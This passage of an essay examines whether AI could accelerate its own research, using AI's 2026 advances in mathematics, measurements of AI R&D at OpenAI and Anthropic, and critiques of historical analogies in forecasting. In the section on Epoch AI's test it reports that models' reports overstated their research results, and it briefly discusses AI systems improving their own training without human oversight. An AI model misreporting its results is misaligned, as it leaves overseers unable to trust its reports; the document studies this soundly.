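On the other reading, AI differs from chips, corn and medicine because it could come to do most of the research that improves it. Research effort would then keep growing after the supply of people and money had leveled off. The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found would not rule this out. Chips had a ratio well above 1 despite falling productivity, but they could not do their designers' jobs.

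No field's product has ever done nearly all of that field's research, so history gives much more support to the first reading but is weak evidence against the second. AI systems already do a growing share of the work at leading companies, but Jones's model implies that the work they don't yet do matters most. The most informative evidence would be a company's software improving faster and faster while its computing for experiments stayed the same. If software progress instead slowed whenever growth in the supply of chips slowed, forecasters would have good reason to treat AI like the other fields.

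## Mathematics in 2026 as a preview of AI research

Jones named pure mathematics as a field that very capable AI could speed up enormously. AI systems did speed it up in 2026, and some forecasters now use mathematics as an analogy for AI research itself. Patel argued for this analogy at length in November 2026. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of what happened in mathematics.

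His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems went from weak to superhuman at well-posed mathematical problems within about three years.
2. Much of AI research also consists of well-posed problems, because a new method either improves a measured result or doesn't.
3. AI research rewards persistence and the combining of known ideas, which current systems are unusually good at.
4. AI research needs little new theory.

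If these hold, AI systems should soon match the best AI researchers and speed up AI research as they sped up mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) imagines AI companies making as much progress in one year as they made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He says today's systems aren't good at everything, since GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos.

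### What AI systems did in mathematics

In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high school mathematics was still a challenge for models in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant only for top experts. AI's effect on mathematical research came later and faster. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University recalls that he was still telling audiences in January 2026 that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics.

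In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it together for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Patel estimates that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to think that much. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

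Famous successes show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, some by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Because the count also includes the problems that remain unsolved, a company can't improve its results by publicizing only its successes.

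The result also reverses an older argument for expecting slow progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* suggested that how long people take to solve mathematical problems might help predict how long open theoretical problems in AI will take. Davidson later used the resulting rate, about 1 in 170 problems solved per year, as one input to his prior for AGI. At that rate, one problem on a list of 100 would be solved about every 20 months. The recent pace is roughly a hundred times as fast, although it comes from a different list of problems.

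#### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. The percentages in the last column use this total as the denominator.

| Outcome | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
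| Full solution | About 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | About 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean, a proof-checking language | About 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The model therefore failed on about nine problems in ten. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Even so, the success rate is remarkably high for problems that specialists had not solved. The 372 include 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models ranked that list by importance, and ProofAtlas says the ranking is not an expert consensus.

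The results were also cheap. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from one agent working from one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, including them raises the cost of each success about 11 times, to between $1,000 and $11,000.

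It is unclear how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the release, Henry Wilton complains that the company did not explain its selection. If it left out problems that looked hopeless, the model's success rate would be lower on open problems in general than on this set, though this doesn't affect djbinder's count.

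Patel concedes that progress has favored some parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, so a long search might find one without much insight. But he may have conceded too much, since only about a fifth of the October results are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results from the past decade.

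### Checking a proof and testing an AI idea

A mathematician can often check an answer far more cheaply than find one. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a set of unsolved problems chosen so that a computer program can check any proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which every pair of rows agrees in exactly half of its positions. To check a proposed table, a program compares about 223,000 pairs of rows, which takes a moment. Checking is also possible for proofs too long for anyone to read. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

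Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model, which uses chips and takes time. Patel and his collaborators studied whether better data or better model designs explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In his replies to objections, Patel says the study used between tens of thousands of dollars' and $100,000 worth of computing. By comparison, OpenAI's model solved ten major mathematical problems in August with tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

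This difference matters most when few attempts succeed. Suppose an AI company has 4,000 ideas for improving its models, and 9 percent of them work. If a small experiment costs $10,000, testing them all costs $40 million, which a leading company could afford. If a convincing test costs $1 million, the total is $4 billion, and the company has to choose which ideas to test. Good judgment about which ideas are promising then matters much more than in mathematics, where a company can try everything and keep what passes.

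A positive result in AI research is also less final than a mathematical proof, because a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a method at several model sizes and extrapolating, as they do with scaling laws. They still have to pay for the larger runs, and an unexpected result at full scale can waste months.

#### Who defines the score?

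Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects instead that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat on.

Patel replies that good scores already exist. In pre-training, researchers measure how well a model predicts text that it has not seen, and this measure is the very thing they are trying to improve. He also suggests tests that would suit any kind of AI:

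- how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen;
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve;
- whether a system that has seen only text written before 1700 can work out general relativity.

He adds that a real advance tends to raise many scores at once. For instance, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also worked for general text and images.

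Prediction of unseen text fits Patel's argument well, since it is precise and researchers can measure it after every run. The other tests are less convenient, because researchers must train a system before they can see how it learns a new game, and the general relativity test needs a model trained from scratch on old text. These tests are better for confirming a large advance than for choosing among thousands of small changes. Patel is probably right that AI researchers have more reliable scores than researchers in most fields, but this does not make their work as easy to check as mathematics.

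Wu also doubts that AI systems can simply produce the data they need to improve. Patel's costly study supports Patel's answer to this doubt. It compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the progress than model design did. Most of the gains in data came from better ways of filtering and generating text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in the subjects the text covers, so an AI system good at machine learning might also be able to do it. However, public datasets only partly reflect what leading companies use, and some of those companies' training data may require experts in law, medicine or other fields.

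### Is solving problems enough?

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, argues that mathematics is more than proof and sees very little evidence that current AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Many mathematicians agree. In the collection of reactions to OpenAI's release, Nicholas Williams writes that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding.

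Patel points out that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. More importantly, he thinks the abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians gain little from a list of settled conjectures unless it leads to new ideas, while AI companies mainly want to know which methods produce better models. He therefore thinks that working through thousands of possible improvements would be an excellent way to do machine learning, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

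The history of deep learning, which advanced without much theory, partly supports him. But Ord's objection is about questions as well as theories. Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians developed over decades or even centuries, and OpenAI could draw 4,000 problems from it. AI researchers have no comparable list of precise problems whose solutions would clearly make models better. Someone has to choose what to try, and that choice matters more as experiments become more expensive.

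#### Combining known ideas

Patel's claim about combining ideas has good support in mathematics. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite techniques in the October papers, where the model had used it to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart." Another paper contained the first substantial progress in decades on where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. Leech and colleagues note that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Not every result came from combining existing ideas. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

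For AI research, Patel relies on the history of the transformer. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers had seen that attention, a mechanism that lets a model relate distant parts of a text, could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have combined these ideas two years earlier. If so, a system that had read every paper and could work without getting bored might have done it.

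This is only one case, and the right combination is easier to see in hindsight. In 2015 researchers could have combined their ideas in many other ways, most of which would have failed. An AI system would have had to recognize the right combination or test many wrong ones. If leading companies have overlooked many useful combinations, AI systems could produce a burst of progress by finding them. The length of the burst would depend on how many there were.

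### How well AI systems do AI research

Forecasters no longer have to rely only on the comparison with mathematics, because AI systems already do some AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern," by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

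A November follow-up under the same main title shows how uneven these abilities are. OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

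The average is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may keep the hardest or vaguest ones for themselves, which would make the agents look better. They may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent could understate the progress. Agents that fail more than half the time can still be very useful if a failed attempt uses few resources and a researcher can spot it quickly.

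Epoch AI's October test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measured invention instead of assistance. Two models tried to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

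Patel's premises imply that this task should suit AI, because the task has a measurable goal and rewards persistence. The models' failure is therefore evidence against his view, but only weak evidence. Even in a year when AI transformed mathematics, OpenAI's model failed on nine out of ten mathematical problems. If each of Epoch's two models had an independent 9 percent chance of success, both would fail more than 80 percent of the time. A fair comparison would need hundreds of research problems and a budget large enough for the experiments.

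More worryingly, the models' reports overstated their results. Lean rejects a mathematical proof with a gap, however confidently the model presents it, but in AI research someone has to read the code and perhaps rerun the experiment. If a company tested thousands of ideas this way, finding the real improvements among the exaggerated ones could take much of the time it had saved.

#### Progress at Anthropic

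METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on a whole company. It examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

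The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

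METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't fully check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

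The estimate of AI's share has drawn a strong reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers with more ideas need more computing to test them. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If computing stayed fixed, AI would have to multiply research labor by about 3.5 to double the pace of progress. If a company also doubled its research computing, doubling the labor would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to add computing in proportion as its researchers become more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

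His estimate depends on how much Anthropic expanded its computing for experiments, but the general point holds for any model in which ideas and experiments both matter. In mathematics, OpenAI could solve hundreds more problems by running its model more. A company that runs more AI researchers, however, also needs chips for their experiments, and these may well be the same chips that run the researchers.

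In a November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that evaluators find it increasingly difficult to measure those skills. Companies also report progress on their own scales. Anthropic said that Claude "led" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Patel cites this as evidence that AI is already speeding up the field. The figure shows rapid adoption, but a system can lead a quarter of the work without making the company a quarter faster, especially if the remaining work limits how fast the company can go.

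### The same technology in both fields

Molecular biology, fission and superconductivity can guide forecasts about AI only if AI resembles them in the relevant ways. Patel's comparison is different because the same AI systems work in both mathematics and AI research. A model that can search for a proof, find a useful technique in a distant subject and continue after a hundred failed attempts has the same abilities when applied to a machine-learning problem. The argument is therefore partly causal, and it meets Hesse's requirement of a causal connection more directly than any historical comparison can. It remains open whether something in AI research blocks the effect.

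The history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, somewhat supports such a transfer. Patel says that developers first got these models working on high school mathematics and simple programming problems, then found them useful in many other areas. Noam Brown of OpenAI says the models score higher on almost any reasoning test as they spend longer on an answer. If AI research works the same way, companies can buy better research by paying for more thinking, at least until they run short of chips for experiments.

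Mathematics and AI research use the same AI models, so mathematics is not independent evidence about how far AI will go. People already use mathematics to measure AI's progress, so Patel is partly extending a trend from a task where AI is strong to one where it is weaker. If the models stopped improving, both fields would slow down. Forecasts should therefore gradually come to rely on direct measurements of AI research instead of the comparison. In those measurements so far, AI helps substantially with well-defined tasks and does much worse on open-ended ones.

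Mathematics also provides little evidence about feedback, because proving the Riemann hypothesis does not make a model noticeably smarter. In AI research, a better training method makes the next model a better researcher. Patel's argument relies on this loop to get from excellent AI researchers to superintelligence by 2030, and whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

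Ege Erdil expressed doubts about this loop in the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. He points out that an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data would require gains to continue through many factors of ten before fading, and he thinks the existing evidence is too weak to make that likely within three years. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies will probably automate their research process by 2029 at the latest, and that limitations such as AI systems' need for large amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

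Erdil does not predict a slowdown. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His view that chips and data will limit what AI systems can achieve by 2030 is compatible with everything Patel says about mathematics, and with AI systems becoming excellent at well-posed research problems.

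## General weaknesses of historical analogies, and the replies

Mathematics is an unusual source field because the same AI systems work both in it and in AI research. Forecasters who compare AI with molecular biology or fusion have no such link. Their arguments can go wrong in eight ways that have little to do with biology or physics, though most have at least a partial remedy.

### The reference class problem

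In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to reach sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and tuberculosis patients have different death rates. Any case belongs to many such classes, and its probability depends on which one a forecaster uses. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this difficulty the reference class problem.

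Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the length of software tasks that AI can complete will keep growing at its present rate for ten more years. Three classes seem reasonable, and invented figures for them might look like this:

| Class | Cases | Kept their pace for ten more years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fields that have just had a breakthrough in method | 40 | 12 | 30% |
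| Technologies in the middle of an investment boom | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Computing technologies with a decade of steady exponential progress | 20 | 14 | 70% |

AI belongs to all three classes. Averaging their base rates gives 38 percent, which isn't the rate for any of them and hides how much the rates differ. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But perhaps only two technologies besides AI have had a breakthrough, a decade of steady progress and an investment boom, and two cases are too few to estimate a frequency.

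A better remedy is to narrow the class only by features that change the outcome. If computing technologies with investment booms kept their pace about as often as those without, the forecaster can ignore the boom. Twenty cases allow only a rough check, so the forecast may still need to be a wide range.

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of the reference class problem affect people who treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency, not only those who treat it as a frequency. A forecaster who trusts intuition still has to decide which resemblances to take seriously.

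*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three analogies: nuclear technology for AI's risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its spread among users. Using several analogies is reasonable here because each answers a different question. It would not help with the software forecast, where three classes give different answers to the same question.

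### Missing failures

Fields that fail early leave few papers and attract few historians, so a list of past cases usually overrepresents successes. Suppose 100 fields once had money, good tools and talented people, and 20 of them advanced quickly. Historians wrote about 18 of the 20 successes but only 12 of the 80 failures. A forecaster who relies on their books finds 18 successes among 30 fields and reports a base rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

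The size of the error depends on how much likelier a success is to leave a record:

recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)

In this example the shares are 90 and 15 percent, so the recorded odds of success are six times the true odds. A forecaster who knew that could divide the recorded odds of 18 to 12 by six and recover the true rate of 20 percent. A forecaster who guessed three instead would get 33 percent. Nobody knows the real ratio for research fields, so this correction is mainly useful for seeing how far a base rate could fall.

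A safer method starts from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every program a funder launched in a given year. Snodin and Kinniment had no such list for their ten fields. Even a funder's list leaves out ideas that no funder would support.

### Cases that share their causes

Ten past cases provide less evidence than ten independent ones if the same events shaped several of them. The Second World War sped up both nuclear energy and electronic computing. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of early molecular biology and also for part of the Dartmouth workshop on AI. DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits and RNA vaccines all benefited from better tools for handling genetic material.

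Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss of information when every pair of cases is equally correlated:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose eight of ten fields advanced quickly. If the fields were independent, the standard error of this 80 percent rate would be about 13 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten fields carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 30 points, so the forecaster can hardly distinguish the 80 percent rate from 50 percent.

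Forecasters can test whether a result depends on a group of related cases by removing the whole group and seeing whether the result holds. In the ten-field study, they would drop all the fields that relied on the same DNA tools, which is a stricter test than dropping three fields at random. They can also look for cases in other countries and centuries, but more distant cases resemble AI less.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If five forecasters cite the same precedent after reading the same essay, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essay itself.

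### Changing the measure midway

Some arguments draw a conclusion about one quantity from evidence about another. A forecaster may observe that well-funded fields grow, note that AI is well funded, and conclude that AI systems will become much more capable, even though the evidence was only about field size.

Leaving out the intermediate steps can make a forecast much too high. Suppose a well-funded field has an 80 percent chance of doubling its papers within a decade. Suppose also that a field that does so has a 50 percent chance of doubling its rate of discovery, and that a field that does both has a 40 percent chance of doubling what its technology can do. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Using the original 80 percent as the forecast for capability would overstate the chance of this sequence fivefold.

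A benchmark score can also stop matching the ability it is supposed to represent. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86 percent, close to human experts. However, Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 percent of the time. The test may have been in its training data, in which case part of its score came from memory.

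The best protection is to state the target's measure before looking for source fields with data on the same measure. If no such field exists, the forecaster can give each step its own probability, as in the example, so that readers can dispute the weakest step.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterward, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

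Hindsight affects analogies by changing which early signs a historian notices. Suppose nine of ten fields that advanced rapidly had earlier produced a surprising result that drew in hundreds of newcomers, but so had 90 of 200 fields that did not advance rapidly. Rapid progress then followed the sign in only nine of 99 fields, or about 9 percent. A forecaster needs this figure, the chance of rapid progress given the sign, rather than the 90 percent chance of the sign given rapid progress.

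Documents from the time give some protection against hindsight. In 1985, for instance, physicists had good reason to expect the highest temperature at which materials superconduct to rise by only a few more degrees, and anyone who thinks the copper oxide superconductors were foreseeable has to explain why so few people looked for them. A stricter method is to describe a field up to some year without naming it, then ask people who don't recognize it to predict the next decade. This is hard with famous cases, since a reader who sees uranium and 1939 will recognize the field and know what followed.

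### What accompanied growth and what caused it

A feature common to most successful fields may not have helped them succeed. Funders prefer fields that already look promising, so funding can correlate with success even if the money has no effect. The invented figures in the table describe 70 fields of this kind.

| | Funded fields that advanced | Unfunded fields that advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Promising early results | 24 of 30 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
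| No promising early results | 1 of 5 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All fields | 25 of 35 (71%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |

Funded fields did more than twice as well overall, but within each row funding made no difference.

Whether this ruins a forecast depends on why funders chose AI. If investors chose it for the same reasons that earlier funders chose their fields, its funding is still evidence of promise, and 71 percent is a reasonable forecast. But the forecast loses its basis if a government funds AI research only because a rival government does, since that funding isn't evidence of promise. The table gives no reason to expect that a further increase in spending would speed AI up.

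Historians can sometimes find cases where a field gained or lost funding for reasons unrelated to its prospects, such as a war, a change of government or a donor's death. These cases are closer to an experiment, but they are rare, so the problem of small numbers remains.

### When the process itself changes

A pattern from the past can fail when the conditions that produced it no longer hold. Economists learned this in the 1970s from the Phillips curve, a trade-off in which lower unemployment came with higher inflation. They had observed it while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that forecasting a new policy's effects requires a model of the underlying behavior, because observed relationships may change with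 the policy.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) applies the Lucas critique to AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil about a graph that showed computing power rising at the same pace long after a $1,000 computer had passed the human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backward, because chips improve through engineers' work, and engineers who think much faster should improve chips much faster.

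The same kind of change could make AI progress depart from any historical rate. Suppose a forecaster expects the next decade to bring ten years' worth of progress at the historical rate. If AI systems double the pace of research after year two, the decade will bring 18 years' worth. Self-accelerating research would be an extreme case of such a speedup. If the pace instead halves after year two because chips for experiments run short, the decade will bring only six years' worth.

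A product can help with research without changing the process much. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), part of a debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky expected a sharp break once an AI system could do AI theory as human researchers do. Days later he proposed a test for feedback. For example, engineers at the chipmaker Intel would get computers from ten years in the future, but none of the knowledge behind them, and the question would be how much sooner the next generation of chips arrived. He guessed that chip performance would double in about 17 months instead of 18, because faster computers would not remove the engineers' main constraints. AI companies could run a similar test by giving some teams a much better model than others.

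Forecasts can also change the process they describe. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI forecasts influence funding, recruitment and regulation. Gordon Moore said that his law for computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," because companies expected to lose if they fell behind the curve. The industry also used the law as a baseline for joint planning, so chip progress was steady partly because companies coordinated. A forecaster who expects AI progress to be equally steady should ask whether AI companies coordinate in the same way.

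To detect a change of regime, Makrehchi proposes five signs:

- simple scaling models stop predicting performance;
- AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and other controls can contain it;
- computing, energy and data stop being limits;
- labor markets, schools and courts cannot adapt in time.

The first, second and fourth signs matter most for forecasts of capability. By late 2026, AI systems were doing some of the research at leading companies, but people still set the research priorities, and computing power was still scarce. The list would be more useful with thresholds, since almost any year of AI progress provides a little evidence for the second sign.

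### Choosing the analogy last

A forecaster who already expects rapid progress can search through historical cases until they find one that supports that view. If ten analogies are all defensible and each independently has a 20 percent chance of favoring rapid progress, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Readers who see only the chosen analogy can't tell how many others the forecaster rejected first.

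Yudkowsky raised this complaint about the outside view in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In the comments, he argued that people search for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, then claim the authority of the outside view. The reasoning goes wrong during that search, which readers never see.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by recording their cases, and their method for turning them into a forecast, before they look up the outcomes. They can also say in advance what would prove them wrong, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have done. They are computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will transform society gradually. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if someone develops and deploys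 strong AGI within the next decade. Critics can still object to their choice of precedents, but Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily replace those precedents with better ones later.

### Can history guide forecasts of AGI at all?

All these remedies assume that some past cases are worth consulting. Yudkowsky doubts this for AGI, but begins with a case where the outside view clearly works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They also said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. They would have predicted correctly if they had relied on their last few essays instead of their plans.

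Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a single barrel. Each essay resembles the others, similar causes affect all of them, and there are plenty of past draws. He thinks an AI that improves itself would differ from every earlier event much more than one essay differs from another. As evidence, he points out that people who take the outside view of such an AI choose different classes and reach incompatible forecasts:

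| Who chose the class | Class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online commenter | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | Nothing will happen |
| Robin Hanson, an economist | New and faster modes of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The economy will double every few weeks |
| Yudkowsky, to illustrate the problem | Changes in what does the designing | The origin of life, human invention | Forecasts that extend old trends will be far too cautious |

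Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis." Whatever happens, someone will be able to say that AI turned out to resemble their class all along.

Hanson's version has the most numbers. As Yudkowsky summarizes them, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy most recently every 15 years. The three transitions therefore sped up growth by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. If another transition sped up growth by one of these factors, the economy would double about every five, three or fourteen weeks. Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. Yudkowsky objects that this is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Three transitions are indeed very few, and the series also changes its measure from brain size to population to economic output.

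Yudkowsky would rather reason from causes and accept vaguer predictions. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists very different growth curves. Chess programs gain rating points at a roughly constant rate as their computing power grows exponentially, while chips have improved exponentially as Intel invested exponentially more. Early human brains do not seem to have needed longer and longer periods of evolution for each improvement. Yudkowsky treats all of these as facts that a good theory of how intelligence and effort produce results should explain, rather than as rival precedents.

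#### A line without a finish

Extending AI's own trends avoids having to choose a reference class, but it faces another objection. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line which has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but it is hard to know which height on the graph matters. Researchers can project a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They could find out what perplexity a model needs to play chess well only by building the model and trying it.

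Sarma and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI's uneven abilities. A system that surpasses people in 80 percent of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

Comparisons with other fields might show how long rapid progress usually lasts, but they seldom show how much progress AGI requires. AI forecasters can at least choose a scale that is easier to interpret, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete. It is easier to imagine what a company could do with an AI that finishes month-long projects than with one that has a perplexity of 5. Even so, jobs include work that no one has defined as a task, so it remains uncertain what task length would correspond to replacing a researcher.

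#### The case for precedent

Hanson replies that the alternative to precedent is worse. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), he argues that people can invent new theories and concepts far too easily, and that they should find out which ones are useful by trying them on familiar matters, where evidence is plentiful. For example, a company that doubts whether prediction markets can forecast the distant future should first test them on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time. When people have to think about something remote, they should use ideas that have passed such tests.

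Yudkowsky challenged this advice by asking whether anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence before humans existed, using only concepts tested on earlier animals. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This matters because AGI may be that kind of event. A good record on familiar questions also doesn't guarantee good forecasts on strange ones. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about skilled forecasters, who built their reputations by predicting current events a short time ahead.

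Hanson also denied ever trying to end the discussion by appealing to the outside view. He thought inside and outside views differ by degree, depending on how far their concepts stray from familiar, observable features. He asked Yudkowsky to say what concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well earlier forecasters had done with them. The request is fair because a causal model built from untested concepts can be wrong in as many ways as an analogy and may be harder for an outsider to check.

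In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list, one participant suggested looking for precedents even for events called unprecedented, by collecting past predictions of such events and counting how many came true. Another replied that if no reference class is immediately obvious, making one up doesn't give an outside view. The count would still be useful, but it would depend on whether the compiler included mostly religious prophecies or mostly scientific proposals.

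Makrehchi argues more broadly that history contains no true singularities, and lists disruptions that societies absorbed, from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, plants, animals and diseases between continents after 1492. It killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas, so only the survivors can be said to have absorbed it. The list also suffers from a selection effect, because nobody could have compiled it after a disruption that ended civilization.

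#### Kokotajlo's proposal

Some of this dispute comes from the term "outside view," which Kokotajlo wants people to drop. He once encouraged people to take the outside view more often, but in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay he guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of the term still involve a reference class. He suggests about a dozen plainer labels, including "reference class forecasting," "analogy," "trend extrapolation," "deference," "intuition" and "wild guess."

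Kokotajlo still supports using history, and says he loves reference classes. He accepts that people may reasonably correct a forecast for bias by an amount they choose intuitively, but he objects to calling this the outside view. The research on planning showed that statistics from similar cases can correct a biased estimate, but it didn't show that doubling an estimate because "things take longer than people expect" works equally well.

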